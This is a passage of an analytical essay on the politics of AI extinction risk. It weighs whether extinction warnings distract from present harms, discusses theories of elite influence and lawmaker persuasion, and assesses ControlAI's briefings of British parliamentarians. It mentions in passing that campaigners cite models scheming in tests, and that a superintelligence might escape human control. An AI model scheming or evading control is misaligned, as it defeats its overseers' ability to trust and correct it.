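Catastrophic risk has still gained attention from lawmakers. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which Swoboda and colleagues cited as evidence that politicians were not neglecting present harms. California passed a catastrophic-risk law the following year, which weakens their example. But legislation on present harms also kept growing, and the distraction hypothesis is correct only if that legislation grew more slowly than it would have without talk of extinction.

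Bill counts can't show whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They also give every bill equal weight, though one contested bill on advanced models may take up more hours of hearings and lobbying than twenty bills on deepfakes.

The critics have better evidence from diplomacy. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables about risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That may be a sensible division of labour, but it meant that present harms got less attention at a meeting attended by heads of government and company bosses.

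People who want less regulation of any kind have been a more obvious obstacle to laws on present harms. Republican senators tried and failed to suspend state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump issued an order setting up a task force to challenge them in court. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) concludes that such efforts may have reduced the number of states regulating AI. Trump later called the extinction warnings a hoax, so it is hard to blame the warnings for his order. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* does suggest that opponents of ordinary regulation find apocalyptic talk a useful diversion. Opponents could use it that way, but Trump attacked the state laws directly.

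### Research and money

Research on existential risk has not visibly overwhelmed research on present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for work on AI safety, which includes existential risk, and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Much safety research appears only online and not in conference proceedings, so safety's true share is probably larger.

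Safety and ethics together made up about 6% of the 102,329 papers in the collection. A researcher who takes up safety is therefore more likely to have come from other AI research than from ethics, unless researchers in both fields come from the same small group of people worried about AI.

The two fields don't seem to share many people. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. But about half of the authors with at least two papers had published work that touched on both, which suggests more overlap than the collaboration figure does.

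Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used an AI model to judge how far 3,555 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile, and ethics papers were more often hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as deliberate refusal, but a paper on faulty face recognition that never mentions superintelligence would count as disengaged, even though its authors may not have avoided the subject deliberately. Most researchers in both fields appear to ignore the dispute.

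Any diversion of money from work on present harms is harder to trace. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), which is scornful of the warnings, quotes a guess by the AI critic Gary Marcus that "doomers" may have raised close to a billion dollars, or more. Even if he is right, the donors might not otherwise have funded work on present harms. They might have given the money to pandemic prevention, or kept it.

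Foundations kept funding work on present harms after the extinction statement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but foundations plan months ahead, and figures from 2023 would not show a slow shift in priorities over the following years.

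### Newsrooms

The critics have a stronger case about news coverage, at least for September 2026. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly questioned the claims of Coxon and Hubinger because they assumed that people who build AI must know best. When Hinton defended Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god." Bender objected to how news outlets decided who counted as an expert, saying they either left out critics of the industry or brought them in as token sceptics.

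This complaint is narrower than the distraction hypothesis and easier to believe. Extinction stories could increase coverage of AI overall while reducing the share that goes to researchers on bias or labour. Testing this would require counting stories and quoted experts before and after the warnings, but the critics offer examples instead. Swoboda and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for 2023, reporting that Google searches related to AI ethics and present harms grew or held steady while concern about existential risk was rising. However, searches reflect what readers want to know, which may differ from what editors publish.

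### Whether present harms crowd out extinction risk

If attention is limited, talk of present harms should also distract from the risk of extinction. Some people who fear extinction complain that smaller problems have drawn attention away from it. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known advocates of halting AI development. Some campaigners add that Republicans who dislike work on bias have come to distrust anything called "AI safety", so they won't listen to warnings about extinction.

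The state bills fit this complaint better than the original hypothesis, because far more of them address present harms than catastrophe. Newsom's 2024 veto fits it too. One of his reasons was that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones, so concern about other risks helped stop a law on catastrophe. He also said that the bill might burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, which could have been enough reason on its own.

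But the small share of attention given to extinction doesn't prove that present harms crowd it out. Legislators may write more bills about chatbots because parents ask them to and because they know how to write such laws. Anyone who rejects the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, for lack of evidence about what would have happened otherwise, should reject the reverse claim for the same reason. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a group who read only about present harms, so they are well suited to testing the reverse claim, but the published analysis concentrates on the effects of the extinction headlines.

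### Whether the two concerns reinforce each other

Attention to one danger from AI may draw attention to others. In Study 1, extinction headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing present harms, but in Study 3 the effect was weaker and could have been due to chance. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction and general pessimism about AI rose together, though both could have been responses to the same news.

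The case is better for policy. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price cites as a reason to expect this that decisions made now about a technology can limit later choices. A government with an agency that inspects AI models for discrimination already has staff and legal powers it could use on more dangerous systems.

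President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 when extinction was widely discussed, addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. Narayanan cites the order as an early case of the safety and ethics camps benefiting from each other, even though they are generally reluctant to work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields worry about opaque models, irreproducible results and weak governance.

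Swoboda and colleagues reject the distraction hypothesis but concede that there are some real trade-offs between reducing present harms and preventing extinction. They give the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which matters a great deal for some present harms but may do nothing to stop a superintelligence from escaping control. Outside audits could serve both purposes, but a regulator with only one team of auditors would still have to decide whether to test a model first for biased hiring advice or for help with making pathogens.

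## Why influential people are seen as the lever

Campaigners who want governments to act on extinction risk can try to persuade millions of voters or a much smaller number of elites. Elites are people whose decisions or public words carry unusual weight, such as legislators, officials, company heads, leading scientists, editors and religious leaders. Campaigners who favor concentrating on elites argue that a few people decide what happens on technical issues that most voters rank low. They also argue that these few people know little about the risk but that a good explanation can persuade them, and that the public then takes its view from the leaders it trusts. In their view, winning over one such person is worth more than winning over many voters.

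The conclusion depends on how hard people are to persuade as well as how much influence they have. If persuading a senator takes as much work as persuading 10,000 voters, the senator needs more than 10,000 times a voter's influence over the outcome to be the better target. A committee chair who decides which bills get a hearing may well have that much, but a new member of the minority party may not. Whether the public follows officials hardly matters to the argument if officials can pass a law without public attention. But the argument fails if somebody else makes the decisions, or if officials rarely change their minds.

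### Who decides when few voters are watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, a subject most voters ignore. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), he concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He calls policymaking on such subjects quiet politics. Politicians gain few votes by learning about these subjects, so they rely on people who already know the details. Extinction risk from AI looked like a quiet issue before September 2026, because so few American voters ranked AI among their top issues.

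Culpepper's theory, though, explains why companies win. If a few people decide and they listen to business, a campaigner who works quietly is competing where companies are strongest. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper notes that expert committees tend to favour business because firms appoint many of their members. Outsiders can rarely challenge this unless businesses disagree among themselves. AI companies do disagree about regulation, and some of their staff warn of extinction, so campaigners on AI have a better chance than most outsiders.

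The main criticism of the theory is that issues with little public attention can gain it, and that companies can also win public fights. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, point out that only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns in March 2014. Two years later the country voted to leave the European Union, against the wishes of many large companies. An issue's low ranking today is therefore a poor guide to who will decide it in five years. German banks, by contrast, campaigned publicly against the European Union's rules on bank capital, arguing that they would cut lending to small firms, and got the rules loosened.

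In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with the preferences of average Americans, affluent Americans and interest groups. Once they accounted for the other groups, they found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect on whether a policy was adopted, while those of the affluent and of business groups had a substantial effect.

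Critics reply that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. Gilens and Page also defined the affluent as people at the 90th percentile of income, which includes well-paid professionals whom few campaigners would seek to meet. Their study is evidence that ordinary opinion often has little influence on policy, but it doesn't show that a few hundred persuadable people decide it.

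*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that American state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians when choosing issues, and that politically engaged supporters influence them most. A small group of engaged voters who care about AI may therefore have more influence than the issue's ranking in national polls suggests.

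### What officials know about AI

The best evidence on officials' knowledge comes from local government. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, and another 504 in May and June 2023. Across both surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. (The paper's results section puts the first figure at 54%.)

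| Local officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The impacts in the published results don't include extinction or loss of control. The closest is war between great powers, which 56% expected AI to make more likely. An official could know a lot about police software without having heard the argument that a superintelligence might kill everyone, or could feel ignorant about AI in general and still have read Bostrom. The 52% is evidence that officials lack confidence about AI, but it doesn't measure how much they know about extinction risk.

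These officials are also not the people who would regulate the most powerful models. Most (57%) thought their own government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and Hatz and colleagues warn against applying the results to state or federal policymakers.

The 18-point rise in support for regulation suggests that officials' views can change quickly, but it is weak evidence that private persuasion works. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement while the second was under way. Officials were probably reacting to the same events as everyone else. Their expectations about particular effects of AI, such as surveillance and job losses, did not change significantly, so they may not have needed to learn about new dangers to want regulation. The two surveys also had different participants, so they can't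 show how many individuals changed their minds.

Surveys of state legislators are smaller. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 legislative offices, about 2% of those invited. The survey ran from December 2021 to early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Nearly all (96%) supported the "careful management" of AI, but few legislators would probably object to that wording.

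The newest survey covers only Ohio. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll from March 2026, which 40 state legislators answered. Most used AI in their work, but there was still confusion about how to regulate it and who should do so.

### What members of Congress have said

Nobody has surveyed all of Congress about the risk of extinction from AI, but two people have tried to classify its members by their public statements. One of them, who writes as zroe1 on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, published *What Washington Says About AGI* in January 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The writer used an Anthropic model to search the web for each member's statements on AI, then an OpenAI model to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how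 much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China.

*What Washington Says About AGI* lists 21 members of Congress who appeared to take AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies, argued that even a one in 1,000 chance of human extinction would be too high to ignore. But seven of the 21, including six of the ten Republicans, worried mainly or only about losing a race to China.

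The method has weaknesses, several of which zroe1 admits. The first model found no substantial quotations for 151 members, who may know nothing about the subject or may prefer not to discuss it. The scores were noisy, and zroe1 checked only some of them. The evidence for some members is also weak. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list with a quotation in which he calls AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, a view that people who don't expect anything like AGI could share. The list is more useful for finding members who have spoken about advanced AI than for estimating how many are worried.

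Anusha Mathur, a journalist, did the second classification by hand. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, she sorted 256 members into "critical", "positive" and "mixed", using their statements and the bills they had sponsored. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. She didn't classify views on extinction, so her results don't contradict zroe1's finding that members who take AGI seriously come from both parties.

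Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label. Staff of several Democrats objected to "critical", and about a dozen Democrats moved out of that category as a result. Dave Min of California had warned of a possible "revolution" over AI, but his office sent a milder statement that also praised the technology's innovations. Members say different things to different audiences, so labels based on their public statements can't show what they would say in a private meeting or how they would vote.

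These sources make it plausible that many officials know little about extinction risk, but none measures what officials know. The simplest test would be to ask legislators to explain the argument for the risk, and then ask whether they find it convincing.

### Whether officials can be persuaded

Many theories of lobbying assume that information changes how legislators vote. Zelizer noted in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) that there was little direct evidence for this.

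An experiment on AI tested an earlier step, whether legislators would look at the information at all. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and the rest received only a description of the think tank. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, registrations for an online seminar, and attendance. Compared with the description alone, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%.

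One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and others were about competition between the United States and China. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, add that legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to respond. That is encouraging for anyone trying to reach undecided officials. But a click on a link doesn't show that a legislator's view changed, and an assistant may have been the one who clicked. Also, none of the stories they describe was about extinction, which is harder to make concrete than a wrongful arrest.

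Legislators also persuade one another. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that he first grasped the importance of AI in 2023, when Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it the most important issue Congress would face. If persuasion spreads this way, convincing one senior legislator could have as much effect as convincing several junior ones.

Even a convinced legislator may have to wait for the right moment. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes markedly only when three conditions are met at once: policymakers notice a problem, a workable solution is ready, and policymakers have the motive and opportunity to adopt it. Cairney and Jones explain in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (2016) that attention moves quickly from one problem to another, while solutions take years to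 develop. People who promote a solution therefore often prepare it in advance and wait for an opportunity to propose it.

On this view, campaigners should brief officials before an AI disaster or scandal, so that a bill is ready when the issue gets attention. The briefings may appear to achieve nothing for years. But the theory can fit almost any outcome, since a campaigner whose bill fails can always conclude that the moment wasn't right. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars use Kingdon's metaphor superficially and rarely apply its concepts systematically.

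Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones emphasize outside pressure more. As Cairney explains in *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), they think small groups of officials and interest groups keep control of a policy by presenting it as dull or too technical for others. The people these groups exclude look for a more sympathetic court, committee or level of government, or appeal to the public. Policy may stay the same for decades and then change abruptly once new people become involved. Baumgartner and Jones's examples include tobacco, pesticides and nuclear power.

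Their theory supports approaching elites in several institutions, since a state legislature may listen when Congress won't. But it also implies that large changes tend to come when an issue draws public attention. Like Kingdon's theory, it explains such changes better than it predicts when they will happen.

### Whether the public follows its leaders

The classic account of elite cues is John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argued that most people pay little attention to politics and build their opinions from messages that happen to reach them. Those who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also recognise and reject the ones that conflict with their loyalties. Attentive voters in both parties therefore move in the same direction when the parties' leaders agree, and divide along party lines when the leaders disagree.

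Critics think Zaller portrayed voters as too passive. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock told people both what a policy would do and which party supported it. The policy's content affected their opinions at least as much as the party's support did. Voters can also influence politicians, who read polls and repeat what is popular. In spring 2026, many Americans were already concerned about AI ending humanity, though few national politicians had made it a major theme.

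The most trusted messenger may be a local figure rather than a national one. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s which found that opinion leaders in voters' own communities were the main influence on how they decided. A pastor or a union representative could therefore matter more than a senator. That would still be a reason to focus on influential people, but there are far more local leaders than national ones, and each has a smaller following.

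There is also a tension between the lever argument's claims that a few people can decide the issue because voters aren't paying attention, and that voters will follow once those people speak out. If voters do no more than tell pollsters they agree, the few keep control, but if voters start to care, the issue becomes an ordinary political fight that the few no longer decide alone. Campaigners who want both quiet influence and public support would have to work quietly on a bill first and seek public support when it comes to a vote.

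### Quiet persuasion or public pressure

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that elites and institutions decide issues that get little public attention, and see this as a reason to mobilise the public. Without public pressure, they argue, the American government will favour faster AI development, because the technology industry lobbies hard and the Trump administration is sympathetic to it. They point to campaigns that put civil rights, climate and guns on the political agenda, and to research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. The research on interest groups supports their case less than it seems to, because such groups can also influence policy by working quietly.

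The policy writer Anton Leicht draws the opposite conclusion in *Seductive Salience*. Leicht argues that once the public cares about an AI issue, unrelated matters such as inflation and dislike of big companies determine what happens to it, and politicians choose whichever policy suits their existing message. The example is a proposal by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which Leicht considers incoherent even though AI safety advocates had helped to interest both politicians in the subject. Leicht would keep policies that need precision, such as safety rules for the most advanced models, away from public attention.

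Leicht concedes that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution, can't pass without public support, and that public anger is effective at stopping things. When Republicans tried to block state AI laws, opponents who agreed on little else united to defeat the attempt, then divided over what rules they wanted instead. Whether campaigners need the public may therefore depend on what they are asking for. A ban on superintelligence suits a broad coalition because it would stop something, but enforcing it across borders would take the kind of detailed agreement that Leicht thinks diplomats reach more easily in private.

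### Lobbying in the other direction

A later meeting can reverse a legislator's change of mind. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists and nearly 170% more than three years earlier. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that the White House's wish to see companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic succeed had largely displaced discussion of regulating them.

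Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought his colleagues in Congress had grown "much more realistic" and no longer expected an army of evil robots, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. That is one member's impression, and lobbying may not have been the cause.

One reply is that money has less influence than people assume. In *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*, Hillier argues that there is no clear evidence that interest groups are more likely to succeed on an issue when they spend more on it. Another response is to give officials enough knowledge to question lobbyists themselves. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes fellowships that teach congressional staff which questions to ask and which answers to distrust.

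Legislators' party also affects whom they listen to. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a source of advice on AI, but both parties were about equally willing to hear from academics on AI's ethical effects and on security and competition. A Republican may therefore listen more to a computer scientist than to a campaign group, though perhaps not more than to an employer in the district.

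### Turning AI into a party issue

If voters follow their own party's leaders, persuading a leader on one side can turn the other side against the cause. Jacobson and colleagues show how this happened with narrower AI laws. In 2019 Idaho legislators disagreed over whether software that assesses defendants before trial was racially biased. The bill passed unanimously after its sponsor shifted the argument to transparency and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. Two years later, a Colorado bill on AI in insurance centred on discrimination and passed on a party-line vote.

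Extinction isn't a partisan issue in the way that racial justice or taxation is, so campaigners may have a chance at bipartisan support that advocates on those issues lack. That chance may be shrinking. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Magaziner told NOTUS that much of this cooperation later "ground to a halt", and he partly blamed Trump's hands-off approach. By September 2026, Sanders and Trump had taken opposite sides on the extinction warnings.

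Campaigners can try to avoid a split between the parties by persuading prominent people in both before either takes a position. They can also argue that the split would have happened without them. Leicht thinks Sanders's wing of the Democratic Party was going to turn against AI anyway, because the subject fits its case against large corporations. The parties may still not agree on much stronger measures, such as a ban on superintelligence. Jacobson and colleagues found that they agreed most easily on weak measures, such as telling job applicants that a company uses AI.

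### Democratic legitimacy

Private persuasion gives a few campaigners access that most citizens don't have, and they may use it to promote policies that voters haven't considered. Leicht takes this objection seriously. *Seductive Salience* replies that voters elect representatives to work out solutions and can judge the results at the next election. Most Americans also want the government to keep AI under human control, so private persuasion towards that aim is easier to defend than private persuasion against it.

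The reply is adequate for a legislator who listens to experts and then votes in public. But Leicht also suggests that groups on both sides use their political spending to discourage politicians from raising certain AI issues for a time. The reply is less convincing there, because voters can't judge a record on a subject that donors have paid candidates not to mention. Campaigners could partly answer the objection by publishing whom they brief and what they say.

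### Whether warnings speed up the race

Warning leaders that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity will convince some of them that their country or company must build it first. In June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, showed a House hearing a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have escaped human control, and then warned of China's "all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). He later worked on a bill to require that AGI follow human values, so fear of losing control of AI and fear of China dominating it can lead the same person towards regulation as well as towards a race.

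Others favor racing ahead with AI. Michael Kuiken, who sits on a commission that advises Congress about China, argued that it was critical for the United States to be first to AGI, according to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican on zroe1's list, had heard the warning and said that humanity might have been better off without AI, but that it was too late to turn back and there was now a race to win.

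The founding of the leading AI companies is the most disputed example. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky had helped start. Elon Musk warned in 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The next year he founded OpenAI with Altman and others, partly because he didn't trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, to develop AI safely. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more emphasis on safety started Anthropic in 2021. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

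Altman's remark isn't neutral evidence, since it implies that one of the AI industry's fiercest critics is partly responsible for that industry. The companies might have appeared even if nobody had warned about AI. Neural networks made striking progress in image recognition in 2012, computing power was getting cheaper, and Google researchers invented the design behind today's chatbots. But OpenAI made ChatGPT, and its success made competitors hurry. People disagree about how much later all this would have happened if nobody had told Musk and Altman that AI was dangerous, and the order of events isn't enough to show who is right.

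Campaigners can better answer the objection that briefing leaders on AI will make them want it in 2026 than they could have in 2014. Governments already restrict exports of AI chips, and investors have put enormous sums into the technology, so a minister has probably already heard that AI will be powerful and is more likely to be unaware of the danger. Still, a minister who comes to believe that superintelligence is close, but not that its makers could lose control of it, has a new reason to try to get it first.

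## How campaigners try to persuade legislators and other leaders

Campaigners who want leaders to act on extinction risk brief them in private, organise public statements, help constituents send messages, put advisers into government offices and recruit religious, military and media figures. ControlAI, a non-profit with fewer than 15 staff that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has described its methods in unusual detail. It reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs later support its campaign. Nobody has tested how many would have done so without a briefing, and experiments with outside advocacy on less contentious subjects have had mixed results.

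### How a ControlAI briefing runs

ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it started briefing members in autumn 2024. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how the campaigners first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, and cold emails to everybody else worked better than expected. Many people answered only after several reminders, because busy offices tend to deal with whatever is at the top of the inbox. Nobody complained, and some recipients were grateful for the reminders.

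The meeting lasts about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend. Beforehand, they look up what the parliamentarian has said about AI in the official record. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One member of staff thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

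García Martínez starts by giving the parliamentarian the text of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and the list of people who signed it, with time to read the names. A stranger who opened by claiming that AI could kill everyone would have to prove it on the spot. The obvious next question is why the people building AI would sign the statement. García Martínez explains that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they don't fully understand how the systems work. García Martínez then gives examples of models scheming in tests and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before anyone uses them.

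Parliamentarians also want to know whether voters care. ControlAI brings them newspaper articles, which they often ask to keep, and a poll it commissioned from YouGov. In the poll, 79% of Britons supported creating an AI regulator and 87% supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. Both proposals are easy to agree with, and neither figure shows how highly the public ranks the issue.

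Some parliamentarians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to give up shares worth millions so that they could speak freely too. Another parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. The suggested reply is to ask whether boards always prevent harm.

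At the end of the briefing, ControlAI asks lawmakers to support its campaign statement publicly and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation halfway through to ask what could be done about the problem. Since then, campaigners have brought up practical steps earlier in the conversation, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

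Supporters of the short, three-paragraph statement acknowledge that experts and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. They do not ask for a ban, which ControlAI raised later, once parliamentarians knew the subject better.

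### The campaign's reported results

García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. Members of the House of Commons accounted for 42% of the total, members of the House of Lords for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%.

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers briefed had signed. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, later reported on LessWrong, posting as Andrea (2026), that about one in two of the British lawmakers briefed had signed and that British supporters numbered more than 110. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers, a total that appears to include over 100 in Canada and Germany, as well as more than 90 congressional offices in the United States.

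García Martínez thinks support spread from one parliamentarian to another. The first few supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to be the only one signing a statement about extinction. Support then grew steadily with each round of briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters, who started introducing colleagues. The figures fit this account reasonably well. A third of the first 70 or so people briefed became supporters, which is about 23 people. Over the next nine months, García Martínez held about 70 more briefings and the number of supporters passed 100, a gain of slightly more than one per briefing. Some of the new supporters had presumably heard the case earlier and signed late, and others may have signed without a briefing.

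Support can spread in this way on other subjects. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) reports field experiments in an American state legislature in which changing one legislator's position could lead others to change theirs. But the number of supporters would also have risen if parliamentarians were all responding to the same news. García Martínez says the campaign had outside help from sexualised deepfakes, which had made AI's harms harder to ignore, and from visible improvements in AI. Leaders also hear warnings from inside government. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, read from a letter by the government's own AI Security Institute when he warned a committee of MPs in November 2026 that AI could soon do significant harm.

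Miotti credits ControlAI's work with two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, at which he testified. Both Lords debates were in January 2026, and one was specifically about an international moratorium. Anyone can check public debates and hearings, so they are better evidence of attention than a friendly conversation. But they are not votes, and the claim that ControlAI brought them about comes from the campaign itself.

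### Why one in two is hard to interpret

ControlAI has an incentive to report high numbers, since Miotti ends the report by inviting donors to get in touch. That is a reason to be cautious about what it chose to count, though a false list of supporters would be easy to expose.

A bigger problem is that parliamentarians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. The published accounts don't give the number who never replied. If it was large, the one-in-two rate describes the most receptive part of Parliament, and the rate will probably fall as ControlAI works through the rest. So far it has risen, perhaps because the first supporters made signing feel safer or because events made the risk more convincing.

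There is also no comparison group. Some of those who signed might have done so after a two-line email, or after reading about AI in the newspaper. ControlAI could easily have tested this. It set out to contact every British lawmaker but couldn't meet them all at once, so it could have invited them in random order and compared the public statements of those it had met with those of lawmakers it hadn't yet invited.

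Signing also carries little risk for a politician. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the Labour Party's manifesto, which promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. A Labour MP who signed ControlAI's statement was therefore mostly asking the government to do what the party had already promised. The word "extinction" made signing more awkward. Staff and MPs who saw an early draft predicted that nobody would sign it, but more than 100 parliamentarians have.

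A later letter asked for a stronger commitment. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to back a bill banning superintelligence, which his government had declined to support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour members who signed were publicly disagreeing with their own prime minister, so the letter is better evidence of conviction than the campaign statement. However, it came out in the same weeks as the warnings by AI company insiders, which may have persuaded some signatories.

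### Meetings with congressional staff in 2023

Before ControlAI began its briefings, an advocate who writes as Orpheus held 50 to 70 similar meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working for the Center for AI Safety. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, reports that people already working on AI policy had doubts about the idea. Most thought such meetings were important but confusing, and one prominent figure asked Orpheus not to go because a clumsy advocate could damage the cause.

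Many of the meetings came from a short mass email to staff who handled technology policy. Staff were more open-minded than Orpheus expected, and grateful for someone who would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Several said they were worried about extinction, but most of them had no plans to act and were glad that somebody else was thinking about it. They resembled the voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher.

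About 10% of offices said their member was very interested and might introduce or help lead legislation. Orpheus counted roughly four staff members who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, and suspected that most of the trip's value came from finding them.

| | Orpheus, Washington, 2023 | García Martínez, Britain, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 50–70 | 140 introductory briefings |
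| Who attended | Congressional staff, mostly junior or mid-level | Parliamentarians in nine out of ten |
| Main subject | Global security risks, with loss of control as one of several | Extinction from superintelligence |
| Request | No standard request | Public support for a written statement |
| Reported result | About 10% of offices keen to legislate, about four strong allies | Over 100 supporters |

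The two results differ less than they appear to, because the advocates counted different things. Being willing to work on a bill is a much higher standard than signing a statement, and ControlAI hasn't published the share of its supporters who meet it. Orpheus's count is also a personal impression. Both advocates point out that people in politics are too polite to say a meeting wasted their time, so introductions and offers of work are better signs of interest than compliments.

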